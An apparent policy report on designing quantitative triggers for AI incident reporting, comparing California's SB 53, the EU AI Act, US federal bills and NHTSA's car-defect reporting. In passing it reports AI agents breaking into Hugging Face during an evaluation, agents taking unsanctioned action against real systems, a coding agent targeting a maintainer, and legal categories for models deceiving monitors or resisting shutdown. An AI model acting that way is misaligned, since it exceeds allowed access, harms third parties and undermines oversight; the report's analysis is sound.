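# Choosing quantitative triggers that oblige AI developers to report emerging problems

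## What is a quantitative reporting trigger, and what makes one good?

A quantitative reporting trigger is a number in a law or regulation that obliges a company to report to an authority once the company reaches it. Makers of medical devices in the European Union must follow such a rule. Reporting laws for developers of advanced AI mostly require reports after single events instead, such as a death or the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

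In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts that at around 500,000 people. If the share doubled in the month after a model update, another half a million people would be showing such signs. Somebody at the company would probably notice the rise on a chart, but there would be no single date or case to report. A rule requiring a report whenever the share rises by half within a month would oblige the company to report the increase anyway.

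Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition, meaning a continuing low-level harm that affects many people and has no single starting event. They tested ten AI incidents against an eight-step procedure they had devised for deciding which ones deserve international attention. A state-backed hacking campaign passed easily. Psychological harm from chatbots and the mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok (about 6,700 an hour at the peak) passed only because the procedure included a step for grouping related small cases. Ten incidents and a good deal of personal judgement are thin evidence, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on the sample. If a harm is always present, a rule that responds to its presence is either permanently on or permanently off, so the useful thing to report to an authority is an abnormal change in the harm.

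### Kinds of trigger

Most of the numbers in AI law today are coverage thresholds, which determine who has to follow the law. Developers or models above a fixed value take on extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples, including the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations of training compute (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and the EU Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, reserves some of its duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025).

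A reporting trigger marks the point at which a developer already covered by a law must tell an authority something. A coverage threshold determines whether the law applies in the first place, and a developer can cross one through commercial success, without anything having gone wrong. The two are easy to confuse because the same quantity can serve either purpose. For example, a legislature could use a model's score on a test of hacking skill to bring the model under a law, or to require a developer already under that law to submit a report.

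With an event trigger, a developer must report after a single occurrence. With a rate trigger, it must report when the number of occurrences per unit of use passes a set level or rises above its usual level. The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), uses both. Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 88 covers non-serious incidents and expected side effects. The manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity that could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable harm. It must specify in advance how often it expects these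 incidents, over what period it will watch them, and which statistical method it will use.

A number in the text of a rule does not make the rule a rate trigger. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms, counts how many customers a computer failure has hit, and Gomez and colleagues give its lines as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. These numbers measure the size of one event. Half a million separate people having a bad time with a chatbot would not add up to anything under a test built that way. (A capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, is an awkward case. Its score is a number, but a model passes a given line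 once, so a trigger based on it behaves more like an event trigger.)

Periodic data returns are figures that a company files on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. The US rule for medicines, *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR (the online federal code), combines them with an event trigger. A company has 15 days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Everything else goes into a return, filed every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. An early example in AI law is California's law on companion chatbots, as printed in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. From July 2027, operators must file a yearly count of the times they referred a user to a crisis service. The count doesn't trigger any further action, whatever its value. If referrals tripled in February 2028, the state might not learn of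 it until 2029, and then only if someone there compared the two years.

### Reporting is not acting

A duty to report obliges a company to pass on information, while a duty to act obliges it to fix, restrict or withdraw something. The two duties call for different strengths of evidence. The European Parliament and Council separated them for medical devices. The manufacturer reports a worsening trend, and the authority may then make its own assessment and require measures. A manufacturer must report a possible serious incident even if it is unsure whether the incident is reportable. The drug rule in the eCFR goes further. It covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and a company that files a report may still deny that its drug caused harm.

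Gomez and colleagues point out that an AI developer often sees the hazard, such as a user getting help with a weapon, but never sees the injury, while the people who could recognise the injury cannot see the conversation. A law that required proof of harm before a report would therefore require the developer to provide evidence it cannot get. Disease surveillance works similarly. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues explain that a departure from the usual rate can justify an investigation but does not establish that there is an outbreak, which takes judgement and more data to determine.

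### The four candidate measures

Capability evaluation scores come earliest, because a score can rise before anyone has used the model or been hurt by it. The developer usually runs the tests and holds the results, though outsiders with access to the model can repeat them.

Misuse signals are traces of harmful use that a developer's own monitoring finds, such as flagged conversations and banned accounts. Only the developer has them. These signals change once people start trying to do harm, which is sometimes but not always before those people succeed.

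Complaint volumes mostly rise after something has already gone wrong, and the data are scattered among developers, the businesses that build on their models, regulators and public incident databases. But complaints are useful because people notice things that software does not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were incidents in running cloud services, so the figure may not apply to harms among chatbot users.

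Unlike the others, an anomaly rate is a way of reading data, not a separate source of data. It shows whether a count, such as the number of complaints or flagged conversations, has risen above normal. Whoever has the count can calculate the anomaly rate, but it can't reveal a problem earlier than the count does.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten developers each track ten kinds of harm for ten months, which gives a regulator 1,000 monthly readings. One reading might be the number of conversations about self-harm that a developer's software flagged per 100,000 conversations.

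The "per 100,000 conversations" is the denominator, the amount of use that the count is divided by. Without it, the readings would mostly track growth in use. If a developer's flags go from 2,000 to 3,000 while its conversations go from 10 million to 15 million, the rate is still 20 per 100,000 and nothing has got worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count mixes together how willing people are to report, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. Their own search of a public database shows how misleading a raw count can be. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries went from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Presumably nearly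 all of that increase comes from three composite entries, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A denominator corrects for growth in use, but not for changes in who reports or in how sensitively the flagging software is set.

The baseline is the level expected when nothing new is wrong, here 20 per 100,000. Readings vary around it for ordinary reasons, such as exam season, a television drama or a software update, so the trigger has to be set somewhat higher, perhaps at 30. Buehler and colleagues warn that detection depends on the length, stability and quality of the baseline data. Data on new AI products tend to cover a short period and fluctuate widely.

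Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 readings reflect a real new problem. The trigger catches 80% of these, which is its sensitivity, so it raises 8 true alarms and misses 2 problems. It also fires on 5% of the other 990 readings, which makes about 50 false alarms. The trigger's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is therefore 8 out of roughly 58, or about 14%.

Harmless readings outnumber real problems by 99 to 1, so most alarms are false even though the test is right on 95% of harmless readings. People tend to find this surprising. If 100 of the 1,000 readings were real problems, the same trigger would have a precision of 64%. If only one were, precision would fall below 2%. Buehler and colleagues accept that almost no bioterrorism alarm will turn out to be an attack as long as attacks are extremely rare.

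Whether 14% is bad depends on what the mistakes cost. Here is the same trigger with its alarm level set higher and lower:

| Setting | Real problems caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 50%, fires falsely on 1%) | 5 | 5 | about 10 | 34% |
| Middle (80%, 5%) | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |
| Loose (90%, 20%) | 9 | 1 | about 198 | 4% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches three more real problems and adds about 40 needless reports, or about 13 per additional problem. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches one more problem and adds nearly 150 needless reports. The strict setting is therefore best if missing a problem does as much damage as 10 needless reports, the middle one if it does as much as 100, and the loose one if it does as much as 1,000. Choosing by precision alone would lead to the strict setting in all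 three cases.

The general rule is short. Let $p$ be the chance that a given reading reflects a real problem, $C_r$ the cost of a needless report and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. Reporting is worth it when $p \times C_m$ is larger than $(1-p) \times C_r$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_m}.$$

A report should require less evidence than a compulsory product withdrawal, because a needless report does less harm than a needless withdrawal. If missing a real problem does 100 times as much harm as a needless report, a developer should report whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. If a needless withdrawal does as much harm as missing a real problem, the threshold for withdrawal is 50%.

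False alarms wear people out, so a needless report can make later misses more likely. Buehler and colleagues recommend that health departments check whether they ever ignored a real outbreak because of earlier false alarms. Moving the alarm level is one option, but better data or a better detection method can raise sensitivity without lowering precision.

### Six tests for a trigger

Two existing lists cover most of the criteria for a good trigger. The CDC's earlier guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance include sensitivity, predictive value (or precision) and timeliness, and relate them to cost. For coverage thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues ask when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checking matters more for AI than for influenza, because the developer would often supply the number that determines whether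 it must report. Together the lists suggest six tests, which apply to each of the four measures.

- Earliness: how long before serious harm, or how soon after it begins, the measure moves.
- Sensitivity: what share of real problems the trigger catches. To measure this one needs an independent record of the problems it missed, and for most AI harms nobody has one.
- Precision: what share of its alarms turn out to be real.
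- Comparability between developers: whether the same figure means the same thing at two companies. At present it often does not. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users. Its competitor Anthropic has published a rate per conversation, for a different harm (the potential to undermine a user's own judgement), and Gomez and colleagues note that without agreed definitions nobody can compare or pool such data.
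- Resistance to manipulation: how easily a developer could keep the number low without making its product any safer. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.
- Cost: what it takes to collect the figures, send the reports and read them. The reading is easy to forget. Estimates for the US cybersecurity agency's handling of mandatory incident reports run to billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably far larger.

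## What must AI developers report today, and what do those rules miss?

When Gomez and colleagues reviewed the rules on AI incidents in April 2026, they knew of none that required a report when a harm became more common. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives that summer would not require one either. Developers must instead report particular events, and in California most of those events count only after someone has died or been injured. The main exception is an EU rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model.

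### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). Its reporting duty covers every "frontier developer". In the text of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack, that means anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

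- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

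The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

When a developer discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights, SB 53 requires a report only if the developer also learns that the theft led to a death or an injury. The thief may be in another country, and the injury may come months later in a form that nobody connects with the model.

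According to the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover thefts that have yet to hurt anyone. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, the office must send the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first summary appears, there is no official figure for how often developers have reported incidents.

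*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the penalty clause, which covers only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face that fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Kodama and Chen call it otherwise quite similar to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the differences as minor but meaningful. Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. Illinois is the only US state that requires an outside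 audit of each developer's safety practices. An auditor might notice a worsening trend before it produces a reportable event.

Politics probably explains much of the resemblance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, became law. Developers have occasionally published snapshots of how common certain harms are, but Gomez and colleagues point out that developers do not publish continuous figures. A law modelled on industry practice would therefore be unlikely to contain a rate trigger.

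### European rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Gomez and colleagues found that all four categories in the Act's definition of a serious incident apply only once harm has occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

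Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcing it that August. They list four deadlines:

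| What happened | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

According to this summary, a developer must report stolen weights even if no one is hurt. The developer in the example above would have until the following Sunday to report.

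Developers must also report some trend data under the Code. A developer with an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must describe any patterns the developer has found while monitoring the model in use. But a developer that sees a worrying pattern and has had no serious incident does not have to send a report.

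Outside the EU and the US, binding duties on developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the EU and 19 other places that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and reporting duties mostly fell on businesses that use AI, under rules that governments wrote for other purposes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

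### Two federal bills

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered the first bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), on the day of its introduction, 25 June. The second, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Here are the original texts of both bills next to SB 53:

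| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Any theft | Any theft, and attempts with a credible chance of success |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any loss of control | Attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access |
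| Dangerous capability, with no incident | No | No | Yes |
| Near miss | No | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats SB 53 nearly word for word. The bill builds on an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, which closely tracked the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't limit reports of stolen weights and loss of control to cases of death or injury. It also starts the reporting deadline once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, rather than when the developer discovers one, so a company with strong suspicions but no proof would have to report.

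In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The injury condition in SB 53's clause on loss of control would exclude this break-in, which injured nobody. (The law's clause on deception might cover it if the agents had misled OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.) The FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control probably would cover it, although neither text defines the term. It is less clear whether the AI Incident Reporting Act would. That bill covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access, but it exempts some behaviour that a developer has deliberately provoked in a test. The evaluation was meant to provoke hacking, but presumably not of an uninvolved company. This was not an isolated case. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned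 action against real systems or people, across ten evaluation runs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the widest list of reportable matters but sets no figures for any of them. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" that decide which models and developers the law covers. Those developers must report, among other things, capabilities that could materially help someone attack important computer systems or build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. They must also report evidence that a model, when unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Two developers with the same test score could honestly disagree about whether a capability is "material", and the bill leaves open the policy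 choice of whether a score should settle the matter.

The near-miss clause applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. For example, a developer would have to report that its chatbot gave a user working instructions for a nerve agent, even if the user gave up because he could not buy an ingredient. If the developer's filter had blocked the answer, this clause would not require a report.

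The bill's last clause lets the Secretary add any other "capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. A sharp rise in misuse could perhaps count as a combination of circumstances, which would let Commerce create a rate trigger by regulation, without another vote in Congress. Commerce might struggle to do the same for a rise in distress among chatbot users, unless it could show that the rise threatened public safety.

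Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, new language on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

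Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, has since published a revised version without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would rely less on developers to report their test results. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

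### The numbers already in the rules

SB 53 covers developers based on their training compute and revenue, and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 adds spending. Under that act, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside body would also have to assess these companies and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

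The July bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards for compute. The bill directs officials to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, and better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the compute threshold, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

SB 53 requires developers to report even a single injury if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage in the law's definition of catastrophic risk don't apply to these incidents.

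The EU also uses compute as a reporting trigger. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer has two weeks from when the model crosses that threshold or the developer knows that it will, so the notification can arrive before training ends. Crossing the threshold also makes the model subject to the Act's safety duties, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

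The US had a similar rule for about fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

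Compute meets several tests for a good trigger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is roughly comparable across companies, and it is easy to report. But it only indicates how large a model is. If an update doubled the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis, total training compute would barely change, and OpenAI would have nothing new to report under the EU's compute rule. That rule helps the Commission identify which models to watch, but detecting when one of them is causing problems requires another measure.

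SB 53 also requires one scheduled report. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical rule. Internal use matters because a company may rely on a model for months before the public sees it. These filings summarize a developer's own assessments and include no standard figures that would let an official compare quarters or companies.

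### How the criteria perform on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues arrived at their eight-step procedure by cutting down a list of 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as health and finance. An assessor applies the steps in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate it at once, without waiting for proof of harm.
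4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Would containing it take international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Of the ten incidents, five ended in escalation, two in an alert to share information, and three in no action. The escalated cases included two Russian influence campaigns and the hacking, deepfake and psychological-harm cases. One alert concerned Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The other alert concerned a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

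The test applied only Gomez and colleagues' own criteria, not those of SB 53 or the EU AI Act. They drew their conclusions about those laws by comparing the legal wording with what the incidents seemed to require. In the hacking campaign, for example, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. It met their criteria for immediate escalation. Under SB 53, it would count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized only if it had caused more than 50 serious casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight. Espionage seldom causes harm on that scale, and an operation run by human hackers may well fail the oversight condition too.

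Gomez and colleagues' main criticism is that both laws usually require confirmed harm, even for dangers that a developer sees long before anyone else does. This is true of SB 53, but the duty to report stolen weights is narrower than they describe. They cite section 1107 of California's Labor Code, in a chapter about reports by employees, and say the theft must lead to death, bodily injury or property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports is in the Business and Professions Code, and it covers only death or bodily injury. They also say the clause on deceptive models is the only current trigger that needs no confirmed harm. That is true of SB 53, but according to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice now has another, for stolen weights.

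Critics also object that the laws assess each incident alone. SB 53 does define catastrophic risk by "a single incident", and nothing in its list of reportable incidents lets a developer or an official add related cases together. EU financial rules require banks to add together computer failures that have the same root cause. The FRONTIER Act copied the single-incident wording, so it would leave the same gap.

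Their third complaint is that some conditions can't be tested in practice. The EU AI Act counts a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To apply this rule, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. SB 53's thresholds are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of harms that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither threshold. They conclude that regulators need agreed definitions and regular data before they can write better triggers, including ones based on monitoring against a set tolerance, as banks do for fraud.

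Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors could have classified some of the ten incidents differently. Escalation by that route required a severity of level 4 or above. They report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category on the written scale, but they escalated both after considering the cases in aggregate. That may have been right, but it depended on their judgement rather than the written scale. Schwab and colleagues report similar gaps in other countries' rules, though two of them also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The review stops at April 2026, before the two federal bills proposed removing the injury condition for stolen weights and, in one case, adding near misses.

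Some of the incidents would be hard for any developer to report. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that even pooled data from every AI company would not have revealed them. In another case, no rule required OpenAI to share the information it allegedly had. Its systems are said to have flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The eight criteria led to no action because AI was a possible way of detecting the attack, not a cause of it. SB 53 would not have required a report to the state either, since a user's violent conversations fit none of its four kinds of incident.

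## What has early-warning reporting by car makers achieved?

Large vehicle manufacturers have had to send safety data to the US vehicle safety regulator every quarter since 2003, whether or not they suspect a problem. By 2009 the data had helped with 80 investigations into cars and other light vehicles, and those investigations led to 35 recalls. Over the same years the regulator also received evidence of a General Motors defect later linked to more than 110 deaths, but never worked out what the evidence meant.

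Congress ordered the reporting in the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of November 2000. Treads had been separating from Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, and some of the vehicles rolled over. In its comments on the draft rule, *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety put the death toll at more than 200. Before the Act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, relied mainly on complaints from drivers and on manufacturers' technical bulletins, according to a later rule in the Federal Register (2009), the government's official journal.

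Relying on complaints to the regulator works poorly because people mostly complain to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) gives two examples. When the agency started investigating the harness release buttons on an infant car seat in 1996, it had four complaints, and the manufacturer turned out to have 328. In a 1998 case about a harness buckle, the agency had two and the manufacturer had 92.

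### What manufacturers file

The 2002 document is the rule that put the act's early-warning provisions into effect, as Part 579 of the federal transport regulations. Companies file in full if they make at least a set number of vehicles of one type each year, originally 500. So do the makers of child seats and most tyres. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, a car maker must send NHTSA:

- the number of vehicles it has produced, by model and model year, going back ten model years;
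- the number of consumer complaints, paid warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports it has received on each, sorted by component;
- copies of the field reports, except those from dealers;
- a separate entry for each incident in which someone claims the vehicle caused a death or injury, with the date, the place, the vehicle's identification number and up to five components that may have contributed.

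A field report is a description of a fault from the manufacturer's staff, a dealer or a fleet owner. Smaller manufacturers report only deaths. All manufacturers must also send NHTSA copies of what they tell dealers and owners about recalls and repairs.

The component codes are broad categories such as steering, air bags and seat belts, plus fires and rollovers. NHTSA chose them based on which parts had led to past recalls. Manufacturers don't count complaints about anything else, but they count every claim of death or injury and can code it as "other" or "none" if no listed component fits.

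The production figures let NHTSA calculate rates for each model. To set a baseline, the agency also had manufacturers file three years of past figures at the start. It asked only for warranty claims and field reports, because manufacturers had said that old complaints would be the hardest to retrieve.

### Why no count triggers a report

The rule requires manufacturers to report data periodically, however many complaints they receive. A manufacturer with three complaints about its brakes files the same form on the same day as one with 3,000. The rule leaves it to NHTSA to look for trends, ask the manufacturer for more information and decide whether to open an investigation.

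The Recreation Vehicle Industry Association had asked for something closer to a rate trigger, under which a manufacturer would report claims about a critical system only after they passed a threshold number or percentage. NHTSA refused for two reasons. It might lose information from the earliest stage of a problem, and it did not know how to set the thresholds. The second reason seems especially strong. The number of complaints that suggests a defect varies from one component to another, so the agency would have needed a whole set of thresholds before it had seen any of the data. (It had no fixed number for its own use either. No particular count of complaints automatically led it to investigate.)

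NHTSA rejected several other reporting criteria because manufacturers would have had to judge whether each case met them. It had suggested leaving out property damage claims of $1,000 or less, and manufacturers asked to raise the cutoff to $2,500 or even $5,000. NHTSA dropped the idea because many claims do not state an amount, and working one out would take more effort than counting every claim. It also asked for all injuries instead of only "serious" ones, and for all complaints about the listed components instead of only those that alleged a safety defect. NHTSA said that manufacturers often take a narrower view of safety than it does, and that searching for particular phrases would have given them a way to avoid reporting legitimate complaints.

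This is a good argument for scheduled data. The regulator can start collecting before it knows what an abnormal figure looks like, and the manufacturer makes fewer decisions that could delay or suppress a report. The regulator can also spot a suspiciously low figure. If companies report only when a trigger is met, an official can't tell whether a company that never reports has a safe product or isn't counting properly. The drawback of scheduled data is that a manufacturer can submit a terrible figure without having to explain or even notice it.

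NHTSA expected the rule to cost manufacturers about $70 million in the first year and $1.72 million a year after that. It thought they would save $9 million a year, because recalls would start sooner and cover fewer vehicles. It could not estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent.

### The 2015 audit

After the General Motors recalls, the Transportation Secretary asked the DOT Office of Inspector General to examine how NHTSA found defects. The office's report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), describes problems at nearly every step. Manufacturers had 24 codes for categorizing problems in vehicles with perhaps 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could be coded under air bags, seats or the electrical system, and when manufacturers asked which to use, NHTSA's analysts let them decide. Staff said that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor"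 in field reports to avoid the word "fire", which kept the reports out of the fire category.

NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it for this purpose. The director of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a figure, but as their workload grew, they made fewer of these requests, from 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

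The statistical analysis was weak too. NHTSA ran four tests on the counts and a text filter on the field reports, a mix that outside statisticians thought was sound. But it did not consistently establish a baseline for the test results, so staff could rank vehicles but could not tell whether the top-ranked vehicle was unusual. The people who interpreted the results told the auditors that they had no training in statistics. One test gave different answers when rerun, although its developer said that the same data in the same order should always produce the same result.

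NHTSA's main source of information was still drivers' complaints, which arrive separately from the quarterly returns. In 2014 it received about 330 each working day, and one employee did the first sort. He spent roughly half his time on other duties. Assuming that left four hours a day for complaints, he had about 44 seconds for each. He passed on about 10%, with no assurance that anyone would look at the rest again. He estimated that between half and three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part.

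Eight more specialised screeners then decided what to propose for investigation. Four of them said they were less likely to use the early-warning data because it was out of date. A complaint a manufacturer receives on 1 January can reach NHTSA as late as 30 April. The agency accepted this delay in 2002 because it thought monthly reports would be too burdensome and not much more timely.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that officials preferred to open investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in one. One division chief worried that their office would lose credibility with manufacturers if too many investigations ended without a recall. Investigations are meant to find out whether there is a defect, so a recall rate that high may mean the office was investigating too little. In 2013 it turned down 32 of 56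 proposed investigations of light vehicles, 18 of them without recording a reason.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In GM cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. This would shut off the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

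By the time of the recall, GM had sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models involved, and NHTSA had received another 9,266 complaints directly, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Most of these probably had nothing to do with the switch, but a few described the fault exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and explained that a service manager had turned the ignition switch by hitting her keychain with his knee.

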